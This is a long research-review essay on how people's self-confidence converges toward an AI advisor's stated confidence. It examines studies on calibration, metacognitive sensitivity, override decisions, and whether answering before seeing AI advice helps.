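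Participants were sure of 63% of their first answers when they thought their partner was human and 59% when they thought it was a machine, although their first answers were about equally accurate in both cases. Confidence fell by a similar amount for right and wrong answers, so this looks like a change in average confidence rather than in how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When the partner disagreed, participants switched to the human's answer 35% of the time and to the machine's 54% of the time. Both partners were more accurate than the participants, so the extra switching raised final accuracy to 87% with the machine, compared with 82% with the human.

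Sanchez told PsyPost that participants may have assumed the machine was better and lowered their own confidence as a strategy, so they would be more willing to follow it. However, Sanchez and colleagues found that most of the extra switching did not depend on the lower confidence, so people seem to have deferred to the machine mainly because it was a machine.

The partners in this experiment gave only answers, so it did not test convergence. Participants may still have guessed how confident the machine was. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on such guesses, most with 50 to 60 participants and two with more than 100. In most of them, people watched a person or a machine make choices and rated how confident it seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers matched the person and the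 machine on accuracy and response times.

In the four experiments where people watched agents answer questions with right or wrong answers, such as which of two countries had the larger population, they rated the machine as more confident by 4 to 12 points. They saw no overall difference in a task about the emotions on people's faces. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute more confidence to machines when they expect them to be more accurate. To test this, they first showed participants one algorithm performing much better than another. When the two later performed equally well, participants still rated the one that had done better as more confident, by 59 to 55.

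A simple theory of convergence doesn't easily explain these results. If people assume that machines are confident and move toward whatever confidence they attribute to a partner, participants in the experiment by Sanchez and colleagues should have felt surer when paired with a supposed machine, but they felt less sure. Perhaps comparing themselves with a partner they considered superior affected them more than its assumed confidence did, or perhaps people move only toward confidence that a partner actually states. Both explanations are guesses, because the experiments used different people and tasks.

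#### Computers as social actors

According to a well-known claim in human-computer interaction research, people treat computers as social actors, applying habits from dealing with people even when they know they are using a machine. If so, the findings on human partners should largely carry over to AI.

Colombatto and Fleming provide some support for this, at least in how people read a machine's behaviour. Participants thought that both people and robots were surer when they answered quickly, and response time affected their ratings of the robot more. They also thought that both were surer on easy items when the answer was right, but difficulty affected their ratings of the robot only about half as much as their ratings of the person. People seem to expect a machine's certainty to depend less on how hard the item is than a person's does, so they would see it as a weaker clue to difficulty.

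Reading a machine's confidence in a human way is also different from wanting to fit in with it. The explanations for convergence differ in how much they depend on such social motives:

- A person can use an AI's confidence as a clue to difficulty without treating the AI as a social actor, but she has to believe that the same items are hard for both of them.
- She can raise her ratings to gain influence over a joint decision with a machine if her pay depends on the result. A wish to be fair to the other party is less likely to apply.
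- Imitation and copying the scale may need nothing more than repeated exposure to the AI's numbers.

The income study gives little sign that people were trying to gain influence. The shift was not detectably larger in the peer role, where the more confident answer counted, than among people who only watched the AI decide, as it should have been if they wanted influence. The shift was smaller when people received feedback. That would fit people using the AI's confidence as a clue to how hard the task was, but it would also fit people copying the AI's use of the confidence scale, if feedback showed them that their numbers were too high.

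The income study measured only stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether participants privately felt surer. Researchers could test this by comparing a confident AI with an unsure one and giving participants the option of a second look. If the confident AI led people to report higher confidence and take the second look less often, that would be evidence that their private confidence had changed.

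### When an AI's confidence is evidence about one's own accuracy

An AI's confidence is evidence about a person's own chance of being right only if the same features make an item hard for both. Blur in a photograph or noise in a cloud of dots can do this. But if the question is which of two countries has more people, an AI may be confident because its training data contained the figures, which is no evidence about whether the person knows them. Colombatto and Fleming also note that some models become more confident as tasks get harder, the opposite of the usual human pattern. Someone who used such a model's confidence to judge difficulty would adjust her own confidence in the wrong direction.

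Even when difficulty is shared, the AI may be much more skilled than the person. Friedemann and colleagues told participants that their partners had done about as well as they had, which made the partners' confidence relevant to the participants' own accuracy. If a person knows little about how her skill compares with an AI's, *U* in the formula above is much larger. Suppose the AI's average confidence typically differs from her accuracy by 24 points instead of 8. Then *w* is only 0.1, and an AI that is 90% confident should move her estimate from 70% to 72%, whereas the human partner in the earlier example should move it to 80%.

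A person who knows how much the AI's confidence overstates her own accuracy can correct for it. In the income study, the AI's confidence was an excellent guide to its own accuracy but was about 16 points higher than the accuracy of participants working alone. Subtracting 16 points would have corrected for this, but participants without feedback had no good way of finding out the size of the gap.

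Changes in an AI's confidence can be more informative than its average. Suppose an AI that helps a radiologist read scans usually averages 80% confidence but has averaged 65% all morning. The scanner may be producing poor images, so the radiologist would be right to feel less sure about the next scan, even before seeing the AI's answer.

This works only if difficult items come in runs. In the income study the profiles came in random order, so a series of low-confidence predictions did not mean that the next profile would be hard. Participants could learn from earlier predictions only about the task as a whole.

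The AI's confidence was still informative. A participant who thought income was almost impossible to guess from such profiles could have learned from an AI that was 80% confident that the profiles contained more information than she had assumed. It would have been reasonable for her to become somewhat surer that the task could be done well, but the AI's confidence was not evidence of whether she was doing it well herself.

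## What convergence does to override decisions

Li and colleagues worried that convergence could make people worse at deciding when to override an AI. They argued that people use their self-confidence to decide whether to override, and that convergence changes self-confidence without changing skill. If both are true, people who have converged will make that decision using a worse estimate of their own chances of being right.

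In the income study, average self-confidence rose while accuracy stayed level, which supports the second premise whatever caused the rise. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. A shift in self-confidence changes a person's decision only if it moves her from below the AI's confidence to above it, or the reverse. The new decision is worse only if her old self-confidence was the better guide. If she changes only the number she reports and privately feels as sure as before, her own decisions shouldn't change, although a computer that compares her reported confidence with the AI's could still choose differently.

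### Whether self-confidence guides overriding

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* that people's confidence in themselves, rather than in the AI, guided their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The data, published as *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), come from 100 people who solved 30 chess puzzles with an AI's help, choosing their own move first.

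"Confidence in the AI" here means how much participants trusted it. According to Li and colleagues, the AI in this experiment did not display its own confidence. So the result is compatible with the earlier finding from the city-photograph experiment that people adopt advice more often when the AI states higher confidence.

Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves for bad results and kept relying on a poorly performing AI. As Li and colleagues describe it, a less accurate AI caused more joint errors, and the negative feedback then lowered people's self-confidence. People should override an AI more often when it gets worse, but losing confidence in themselves makes them override it less. Feedback reduced the shift in the income study, but it can evidently mislead people who misjudge who made the mistake.

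Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, looked at single decisions. In the first of three experiments, 94 people judged 20 profiles from the same income task, stated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction and then made a final decision. Among those who also saw the AI's confidence, when person and AI disagreed, final answers were wrong more often if the person had been sure of a wrong first answer or unsure of a right one. We would expect this if people keep the answers they feel sure of and give up the others. However, profiles that make people wrongly sure may be harder in other ways.

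Self-confidence and the use of advice can be correlated because either one affects the other. In Colombatto and colleagues' planning experiment, less self-confident people were more likely to ask for GPT-4's advice, and people who declined it became more confident in themselves afterwards.

Higher self-confidence may even improve oversight. Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in their own abilities evaluated the AI's output more actively. But the findings are self-reported, and the respondents' confidence may have reflected real expertise, whereas a rise in confidence caused by convergence would not.

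### When a shift reverses a decision

Suppose a woman's self-confidence is accurate, so that she is right on 60% of the profiles she rates at 60%, and the AI's confidence is accurate too. She is 60% sure of an answer, sees that the AI is 80% sure of the opposite, and moves halfway toward it, to 70%. She is still less sure than the AI. Had she started at 90%, she would have moved to 85% and still been surer than the AI. If she moves by a fraction *w* of the distance, then

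new difference = (1 − *w*) × old difference

When a person's confidence moves halfway toward the AI's on the same item, the gap between them shrinks, but whichever was higher stays higher. The order reverses only if the person's confidence moves past the AI's.

Convergence can still make the comparison harder, because people are imprecise when they compare a feeling with a number. Suppose someone's judgement of the difference between her confidence and the AI's has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the true difference is 10 points, she will misjudge which is higher 16% of the time. If her confidence first moves halfway toward the AI's, the difference falls to 5 points and she will be wrong 31% of the time. This assumes that the error stays the same size. If the error came entirely from her feeling of certainty and shrank in proportion to the difference, she would still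 be wrong 16% of the time.

Convergence in the income study was of another kind. Participants answered first, so they could move only toward the level they had come to expect, about 80%. Moving halfway toward 80% can reverse a decision, as in these two cases:

- She is 60% sure and the AI is 65% sure. She should take its answer, but after the shift she is 70% sure and keeps her own. This is a harmful override: on profiles like this one she will be right 60% of the time instead of 65%.
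- She is 90% sure and the AI is 88% sure. She should keep her answer, but after the shift she is 85% sure and takes the AI's. She has lost a beneficial override, and will be right 88% of the time instead of 90%.

A shift in a person's confidence in her own judgement reverses her decision about whether to override the AI only when the AI's confidence lies between her old level and her new one. If her old level was accurate, a reversal therefore reduces her expected accuracy by less than the size of the shift. A small shift reverses few decisions, and those are the ones where a wrong choice matters least.

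The model by Li and Steyvers can show how the cost grows. If *h* is her chance of being right and the switch point is the AI confidence above which she takes its answer, her final accuracy is

accuracy = *h* × (share of items with the AI below the switch point) + (share of items with the AI above it and right)

We can drop their assumption that her self-confidence is accurate if we keep *h* fixed and let her belief about *h* move the switch point. Suppose she is actually right on 64% of profiles and can't tell easy ones from hard ones. The AI is right on 80%, and its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones moderately well (AUROC2 of 0.76).

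| Chance she gives herself | Items on which she trusts herself over the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64% (accurate) | 15% | 82.1% |
| 66% | 17% | 82.1% |
| 74% | 27% | 81.4% |
| 84% | 48% | 78.2% |

A shift of two points, roughly what the income study found, barely reduces her accuracy. A shift of 20 points lowers it by about four points, and she would do better to follow the AI every time. A small shift does more harm if she already overrates herself. A rise from 70% to 72% lowers her accuracy by about 0.2 points, because the extra decisions she reverses are no longer close calls. For most people, a shift as small as the income study's would do little harm by itself, but a larger shift, or a small one added to existing overconfidence, would do more.

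### Whose calibration improves

Those reversals did harm because the woman's initial ratings were accurate. Someone whose ratings were wrong may benefit from moving toward the AI's confidence. Li and colleagues divide people into four types by whether they are over- or underconfident and whether they are more or less confident than the AI. The table gives an invented example of each, in which the person moves halfway toward an AI whose confidence averages 80%. The last column shows how many real participants Li and colleagues assigned to each type in the AI stage.

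| Type | Answers right | Confidence before and after | Calibration gap before and after | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overconfident, above the AI | 70% | 90% → 85% | 20 → 15 points | 25 |
| B: overconfident, below the AI | 64% | 70% → 75% | 6 → 11 points | 201 |
| C: underconfident, above the AI | 95% | 90% → 85% | 5 → 10 points | 0 |
| D: underconfident, below the AI | 70% | 60% → 70% | 10 → 0 points | 44 |

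Convergence improves calibration for person A and person D and worsens it for the other two. Person D would lose the benefit if she moved all the way to 80%, because she would then be overconfident by 10 points, as far from her accuracy as when she started.

The same shift in confidence can therefore help one person's decisions and harm another's. Person D is right 70% of the time but only 60% confident, so she would accept the answer of an AI that is 65% sure. Once her confidence rises to 70%, she overrides the AI, and the override is beneficial. In the earlier case, the override was harmful even though the numbers on the screen were identical.

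Three quarters of the participants were type B, so convergence would have worsened calibration for most people in this experiment. The exact counts are less reliable. With 40 profiles, someone whose true accuracy is 64% will often score anywhere from 56% to 72%, which is enough to misclassify an overconfident person as underconfident. Li and colleagues also sorted people by their confidence during the AI stage, after any shift had already begun. Someone who started out underconfident but whose confidence then rose above their accuracy would count as overconfident.

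Li and colleagues suggest using these differences in design, for example by giving overconfident users an AI with lower confidence. This might lower their self-confidence, but they might also follow the AI's advice less, as people did with the underconfident AI in the city-photograph experiment.

#### A link that follows from arithmetic

To check their account, Li and colleagues correlated each participant's calibration error (ECE) with the distance between the participant's average confidence and the AI's, holding accuracy constant. In the AI stage, type B participants whose confidence was closer to the AI's had larger calibration errors (*r* = −0.80), while type A participants whose confidence was closer had smaller ones (*r* = 0.99). Type D participants showed the same pattern as type A, but more weakly (*r* = 0.31). The correlations were similar in the final stage.

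These correlations largely follow from how the two measures are calculated, so they are not strong evidence that convergence changes calibration. Among people who are right on 64% of profiles, someone whose confidence averages 70% is 10.4 points from the AI's 80.4% and 6 points overconfident, while someone who averages 76% is 4.4 points from the AI and 12 points overconfident. The two figures add up to 16.4 for everyone in this group who averages between 64% and 80.4%, so when one is smaller the other must be larger. The correlation falls short of −1 because ECE is not exactly the same as average overconfidence. The same pattern would appear in a group that had never worked with an AI if someone measured their distance from 80.4%.

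A better test would compare the same people's ECE before and after they worked with the AI. Average confidence rose and accuracy did not, so average overconfidence must have grown by as much as confidence did, probably about two points.

In the first experiment by Ma and colleagues, 50 participants saw the AI's confidence and 44 saw only its predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their first answers did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment found no evidence that seeing the AI's confidence harmed calibration. But the researchers chose the sample size to detect a fairly large effect, and participants judged only 20 profiles, which gave their confidence little time to converge on the AI's.

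### Calibration and reliance on advice

Li and colleagues next asked whether participants with poorer calibration used the AI's advice worse. They counted two kinds of mistake among the 90 people the AI advised, each as a share of all profiles. *Under-reliance* means keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right, which is a harmful override. *Over-reliance* means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which is a missed beneficial override.

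Participants with higher calibration error showed more under-reliance (*r* = 0.34), less over-reliance (*r* = −0.23) and lower final accuracy (*r* = −0.22). All three correlations are significant, though the last corresponds to less than 5% of the variation in final accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the correlations to the direction of the shift, because most poorly calibrated participants were overconfident and so kept more of their own answers, both right and wrong. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, they lost more right answers this way than they saved.

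On this account, the main danger of a confident AI is that people will override it too often, whereas the more familiar worry is that they will defer to it too readily. Both could happen. A high confidence score beside an answer encourages people to accept that answer, while a session full of high scores may make them more confident in their own judgement. The second effect would matter most when they move on to a less confident AI. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which also found that people who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on an AI too little.

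However, differences in skill could produce all three correlations even if self-confidence had no influence on anyone's decisions. Suppose two participants have the same average self-confidence, and each switches to the AI's answer in 70% of disagreements, however confident they are. The AI is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. The participants differ only in how often their first answers are right.

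| | More skilled | Less skilled |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 70% | 58% |
| Average self-confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 4 points | 16 points |
| Under-reliance | 7% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 10% | 8% |
| Final accuracy | 77% | 73% |

The less skilled person has poorer calibration, more under-reliance, less over-reliance and lower final accuracy, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found. He makes more harmful overrides because he has more wrong answers to keep. To rule out skill as the explanation, researchers would have to hold first-answer accuracy constant, as Li and colleagues did when they related calibration error to distance from the AI.

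The same example explains an apparent conflict with a finding by Ma and colleagues that higher calibration error was correlated with both more under-reliance (*ρ* = 0.40) and more over-reliance (*ρ* = 0.34). They define over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong predictions on which the person's final answer is also wrong, including cases where the person was wrong from the start. By this definition, the less skilled person over-relies more (83% against 79%), although he switches exactly as often. Ma and colleagues caution that the correlations don't establish causation.

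In the peer role, where the more confident answer counted, participants with higher calibration error had more right answers overruled by a wrong AI (*r* = 0.33), more wrong answers chosen over a right AI (*r* = 0.57) and lower joint accuracy (*r* = −0.43). Differences in skill would not easily explain the first correlation, because less skilled people have fewer right answers to lose. Inaccurate ratings probably did some harm independently of skill, as expected when a rule uses the ratings directly. The inaccuracy may not have come from convergence, since people in this role also had a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

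### Experiments that improve calibration

If people override an AI badly because their confidence is poorly calibrated, better calibration should improve their decisions. Ma and colleagues tested this in two steps. They first compared three ways of calibrating people's self-confidence, with 241 participants who judged profiles without an AI. One group had to think of reasons why each answer might be wrong, a second bet on their answers, and a third practised on 20 extra profiles. After each extra profile, the third group learned whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low, and at the end they saw a chart of their calibration.

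Thinking of reasons and practising with feedback both lowered expected calibration error (ECE) compared with a control group, but betting did not. Participants in the control group had the worst calibration, yet they rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than the two improved groups rated theirs. People may therefore not notice when convergence has moved their confidence away from their accuracy.

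In the second step, 117 new participants judged 20 profiles with an AI that displayed its confidence. The researchers randomly assigned 57 of them to do the practice session with feedback first. These participants were better calibrated than the rest, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever party was more confident. This is the best evidence for the first premise, because the difference came from random assignment rather than the participants' own characteristics. But practice might also have taught people to pay more attention to confidence in general, including the AI's.

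The effect on decision quality was mixed. The practice group under-relied on the AI less, but there was no significant change in over-reliance or in accuracy on the profiles where people first disagreed with the AI, which is the strictest test of good overriding. The group's final answers were more accurate than the other group's, but so were its first answers, and its final answers were not significantly more accurate than its first ones. Its first answers were 78% right, compared with 75% for the AI. The practice group had seen the correct answers to 20 extra profiles, so it may have learned the task.

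Better-calibrated people made fewer errors when the AI's confidence matched its answer (high when right, low when wrong), but more errors when it didn't. Even a perfectly calibrated AI produces many mismatches. In the set of profiles that Ma and colleagues describe, the AI was right on six of the ten profiles where its confidence was low and on nine of the ten where it was high. Its confidence was therefore mismatched on seven of the 20 (six right answers with low confidence and one wrong answer with high confidence). Someone who follows the more confident party gains on the other 13 and loses on some of these seven.

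It is therefore uncertain how much damage worse calibration does. Improving people's calibration changed whom they followed but did not clearly improve their choices in disagreements. Worsening it, especially slightly, might also change those choices without clearly making them worse.

### Metacognitive sensitivity

A loss of metacognitive sensitivity would be harder to correct than a loss of calibration, but convergence does not necessarily reduce sensitivity. If a person moves every confidence rating halfway toward 80%, a rating of 60% becomes 70% and a rating of 90% becomes 85%. The ratings stay in the same order, so the person's AUROC2 does not change.

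Her ratings would rank right answers above wrong ones less reliably if they also contained random error that did not shrink. Suppose she rates her right answers 5 points higher than her wrong ones on average, with a spread of 10 points within each group. Her AUROC2 would be about 0.64. If the difference halved but the spread stayed the same, her AUROC2 would fall to 0.57. If the spread halved too, it would remain at 0.64.

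To decide whether to override the AI, she has to compare her confidence with the AI's. AUROC2 compares her ratings only with each other, so an unchanged AUROC2 would not show that her override decisions are safe either.

#### A correlation across people

Li and colleagues report one result that can look like a loss of sensitivity. In the first stage, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (*r* = 0.17). The correlation was 0.06 in the AI stage and 0.03 in the final stage, and neither was significant. They conclude that working with the AI disrupted the relation between confidence and accuracy.

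This correlation is measured across people, whereas sensitivity is measured within one person's ratings. Suppose one participant is right on eight of ten answers and another on six, and both average 70% confidence. Their average confidence doesn't show which of them is better at the task. But if each is more confident in every right answer than in every wrong one, both have perfect sensitivity. The correlation would help a manager decide which employee to believe, but it would not help either employee decide when to override an AI.

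The drop from the first correlation to the last could also be due to chance, since the two differ with a *p* of about 0.09 when treated as separate samples. Participants' accuracy over all 120 profiles had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, and luck alone could produce one of about 4. This leaves little real difference in skill for their confidence to correlate with at any stage.

#### Studies of sensitivity with an AI

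In Li and Steyvers' experiment, AI advice helped people much more when the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. People were right about 55% of the time before advice. They reached 67% with an AI that was right 66% of the time but whose confidence didn't indicate which answers were right. With an equally accurate AI whose confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly (an AUROC2 of 0.99), they reached 78%. They also reached 78% when the AI's confidence was just as informative but the AI was right only 55% of the time.

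On each of 100 trials in that experiment, participants rated their own answers before seeing the AI's. The data could therefore also show whether people's sensitivity changes as they work with an AI, but the published analysis covers only the effects of the AI's sensitivity and accuracy.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measured human sensitivity directly, in an experiment on assistants built from large language models. On the final test, AUROC2 averaged 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group with an ordinary assistant, and the five conditions did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.66). The test had only six items, so each person's value was very rough, and the researchers had to exclude everyone who got all of them right or all of them wrong. The difference of 0.05 is compatible with either no effect or a loss of more than 0.1. Another limitation is that this comparison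 is between using an assistant and not using one, whereas a test of convergence would vary the assistant's stated confidence.

Koch summarises two other studies from 2025. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Von Zahn and colleagues found that explanations that make clear how human and machine reasoning differ can improve people's judgement of their own abilities and their decisions about what to delegate. The first study concerns confidence in the AI rather than self-confidence, and neither study isolates the effect of a stated confidence level.

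None of this work shows that convergence toward an AI lowers metacognitive sensitivity. In the closest experiments, by Friedemann and colleagues, participants' average confidence moved with that of a supposedly human partner, but their AUROC2, a measure of metacognitive sensitivity, did not.

The income study already has the data for a first test with an AI. Each participant gave 40 ratings in each stage, and the researchers know which answers were right, so they could calculate AUROC2 for each stage and average it over the 270 participants. Accuracy was stable across the stages, which suggests that differences in difficulty would not distort the comparison much.

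## Whether answering before seeing the advice prevents convergence

If an AI's stated confidence can distort people's self-assessment, an obvious precaution is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers have mostly studied this as a way to stop people from accepting wrong advice, but it could also protect their self-confidence, though only from one kind of influence.

An AI can change a person's confidence on the current item, because its answer is evidence about that item. It can also change her confidence on later items, if she gets used to the level of confidence it usually states. If she answers and rates her confidence before seeing the AI's answer, that answer can't affect her rating on the same item. But the AI can still influence her ratings on later items, because by the twentieth item she has already seen its stated confidence 19 times.

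In the income study, Li and colleagues had everyone answer before seeing the AI's advice, and self-confidence still moved toward the AI's level. If the AI's stated confidence caused that shift, answering first did not prevent it. Friedemann and colleagues provide firmer evidence, but their participants believed their partners were human. They also rated their own confidence before seeing the partner's answer, and were still more confident with the confident partner than with the unsure one.

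Answering first does not prevent convergence toward a supposed human, and it probably doesn't prevent convergence toward an AI either. It could still make the shift smaller or larger, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

### What seeing the advice first could add

When the advice comes first, a person sees the AI's answer before forming her own. She may anchor on it, that is, stay too close to the first answer or number she comes across.

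Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, observed this among 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI displayed its confidence that each finding was present and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this from the start, and the other eight saw it only after recording provisional diagnoses.

The radiologists who saw the advice first reported 20% of the findings the AI scored just below the cutoff for flagging (55–59% confidence) and 48% of those just above it (60–65%). Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%. The AI was only slightly more confident in the flagged findings, so the radiologists seem to have responded mainly to whether it flagged a finding, and more strongly if they saw the advice first.

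An AI's assessment can anchor people's judgement even after it disappears from the screen. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 260 people to read witness testimonies and rate a defendant's guilt from 0 to 100. A fictitious AI gave the wrong assessment in three of the nine cases. Where the testimonies in those cases pointed to innocence, people who hadn't yet seen the AI's assessment rated guilt at 18 on average. Those who had just seen it rated guilt at 28, though it was no longer displayed.

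Showing the advice first also leaves no record of what the person would have answered alone. To apply the override rule, she has to compare her own chance of being right with the AI's, but she never estimates her own chance separately. If her answer matches the AI's, she can't be sure whether she reached it herself or followed the AI.

If a person sees the AI's advice before answering, her confidence rating combines her own judgement with the AI's. Suppose she would have been 80% sure of one answer by herself, and the AI gives the same answer with 60% confidence. On another question, she would have been 60% sure and the AI agrees with 80% confidence. If their errors are independent and she combines the two sources correctly, she reports 86% both times. A researcher who knows the AI's confidence could work out her original confidence only by assuming that she combined the two correctly, which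 people often don't.

### Accuracy under each order

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with an AI's answer beside the faces, and 40 where they answered before seeing any advice. In the answer-first block, the AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted theirs, and they then had to decide again. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs and did not display its confidence.

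People did better with advice than without it, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders. But the effect of the order depended on whether the AI was right. The figures in the table are calculated from the shares of each type of decision that Kokje and colleagues report.

| Share of answers that were right | AI right | AI wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first, before any advice | 89% | 74% | 88% |
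| Answer-first, final answer | 96% | 62% | 93% |
| Advice-first | 94% | 72% | 92% |

Answering before seeing the AI's advice helped slightly when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, compared with seeing the advice first. Supporters of answering first usually hope for the reverse. Both differences were significant, but each person saw only about three wrong predictions per block, so the size of the harm when the AI was wrong is uncertain.

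Kokje and colleagues attribute the poor result to pairs on which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared. When they leave out these pairs, answer-first does better. However, this removes people's own mistakes from the answer-first block while keeping them in the advice-first block, where an AI that shares the mistake can't correct it either.

A different reason may be that advice is more persuasive when it appears only as an objection than when it is always there. In the table, people gave up a right answer 16% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, which lowered their accuracy from 74% to 62%.

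#### Misleading recommendations

Answering first did protect people in an experiment with more elaborate advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios. For each one, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, using a recommendation that GPT-4 had drafted and Yan had revised. Half the recommendations were deliberately misleading. The main analysis included 72 people who answered first and 76 who saw the recommendation first.

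When the recommendation was misleading, the answer-first group chose both the right plan and the right reason 54% of the time, compared with 37% in the advice-first group. The answer-first group copied the whole wrong recommendation 26% of the time, compared with 47% in the advice-first group. When the recommendation was good, the two groups were about equally accurate (65% and 66%), although the experiment was too small to rule out that answering first modestly reduces accuracy.

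The two experiments differ in ways that might explain their opposite results. The face-matching AI only displayed "match" or "mismatch", while the recommendations in Yan's experiment included a fluent argument for an answer. Someone who reads such an argument first may notice only the details of the scenario that fit it. In Yan's experiment, the answer-first group also saw every recommendation, including those that matched their own answers.

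*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is often cited for the benefits of answering first. The analysis covered 199 people, who picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from pictures of meals and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, ask for the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it, three designs meant to make them think for themselves.

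When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using one of these three designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People who had no AI chose the right ingredient for the same meals 49% of the time. But Buçinca and colleagues combined the three designs in these figures and found no significant differences between the designs, so the figures don't show how much answering first helps by itself. Agudo and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this experiment as showing that people who judged first did better.

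#### Before or after the wrong advice

Agudo and colleagues' first experiment shows why the timing of accuracy measurements matters. They asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases and showed them assessments from a fictitious AI, which was wrong about the last case. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

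However, the 66% describes people who had not yet received the wrong advice. After they saw it, only 43% gave the right verdict, compared with 34% of the other group when they could see the AI's assessment. This difference was not significant (*p* = 0.26). Answering first had led to better initial judgements, but many people abandoned them after seeing the advice.

Few of them adopted the AI's verdict, though. Of the 74 people who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI and 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. The wrong advice mostly left people undecided. On a yes-or-no question they would have had to choose a side, and their doubt would have shown only in their final confidence.

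### The costs of answering first

Someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, equivalent to about 5% of those the AI disagreed with. Judged against the majority view of an expert panel, the AI was correct on about 94% of findings and these radiologists on about 90%. The AI must therefore have been right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements, so the radiologists probably kept many wrong answers.

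Seeing the advice first had the opposite drawback. Fogliato and colleagues separately analysed findings on which they expected experts to agree. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw its advice first were slightly more accurate than those who answered first (96% compared with 94%), and when it was wrong they were less accurate (62% compared with 66%). Across all findings, the two groups were almost equal, at 91% and 90%.

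People sometimes give up their first answers more readily. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people switched in 44% of their disagreements with the AI. They switched 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong, so they were using some judgement about when to give way. They may have switched more readily than the radiologists partly because they had to answer again after every disagreement, whereas the radiologists could leave their diagnoses as they were. The radiologists were also experts and may have had good reason to trust themselves.

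In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solved puzzles, rated their confidence on a five-point scale and then saw an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. For example, if people at one confidence level adopted it 50% of the time, similar people one point higher would adopt it 37% of the time.

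This may be reasonable, since people should keep the answers they have most reason to trust. But it could make answer-first riskier for someone whose self-confidence has already shifted. If a session with a confident AI has raised her confidence ratings by a point without improving her answers, she will reject more advice for no good reason. Under advice-first, she might anchor on the AI's answer before her inflated confidence has much effect. This is an inference, because the study measured existing differences in confidence and did not raise anyone's confidence.

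There is only weak evidence that answering first also takes more time, although one would expect it to. The radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image on average in either order, but individual times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. In Yan's experiment, the advice-first group took somewhat longer, but that group had an extra step, rereading the scenario before giving a final answer.

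The order had a clearer effect on how the radiologists felt about the AI. On a seven-point scale, those who answered first gave it 2.5 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 from those who saw the advice first. The answer-first group called its advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the advice-first group, though that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). Busy professionals may not welcome advice that can only confirm or reopen a decision they have already made.

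### Confidence under each order

In Yan's experiment, whether participants answered before or after seeing the advice changed their accuracy but hardly changed their confidence. Participants rated their confidence in their final answers from 0 to 100. With misleading recommendations, confidence averaged about 70% in the answer-first group and 69% in the advice-first group. The groups were also about equally confident in their right answers (77% in both) and in their wrong ones (63% and 65%).

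Overconfidence was still much lower in the answer-first group, at 17 points compared with 32 in the advice-first group. This was almost entirely because the answer-first group got more answers right, rather than because they were less confident. Yan cautions that the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy does not necessarily reflect better self-monitoring.

The radiologists' AI displayed its confidence, so their experiment comes closer to testing whether order affects convergence in final confidence. They estimated how likely each finding was to be present, and seeing the AI's number first brought their estimates hardly any closer to it. For findings that they and the AI both reported, their estimates differed from the AI's by an average of 15 percentage points when they saw the advice first and 16 points when they answered first. For findings that only the radiologists reported, the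 averages were 33 and 35 points.

A different measure, how often the radiologists wanted a second opinion, suggests that the order may have affected how sure they felt. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, the advice-first group wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time and the answer-first group 6% of the time. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. The AI's disagreement may have worried the radiologists more if they saw it before making up their minds. But these figures are very uncertain because they come from 19 people, some of whom never asked for a second opinion.

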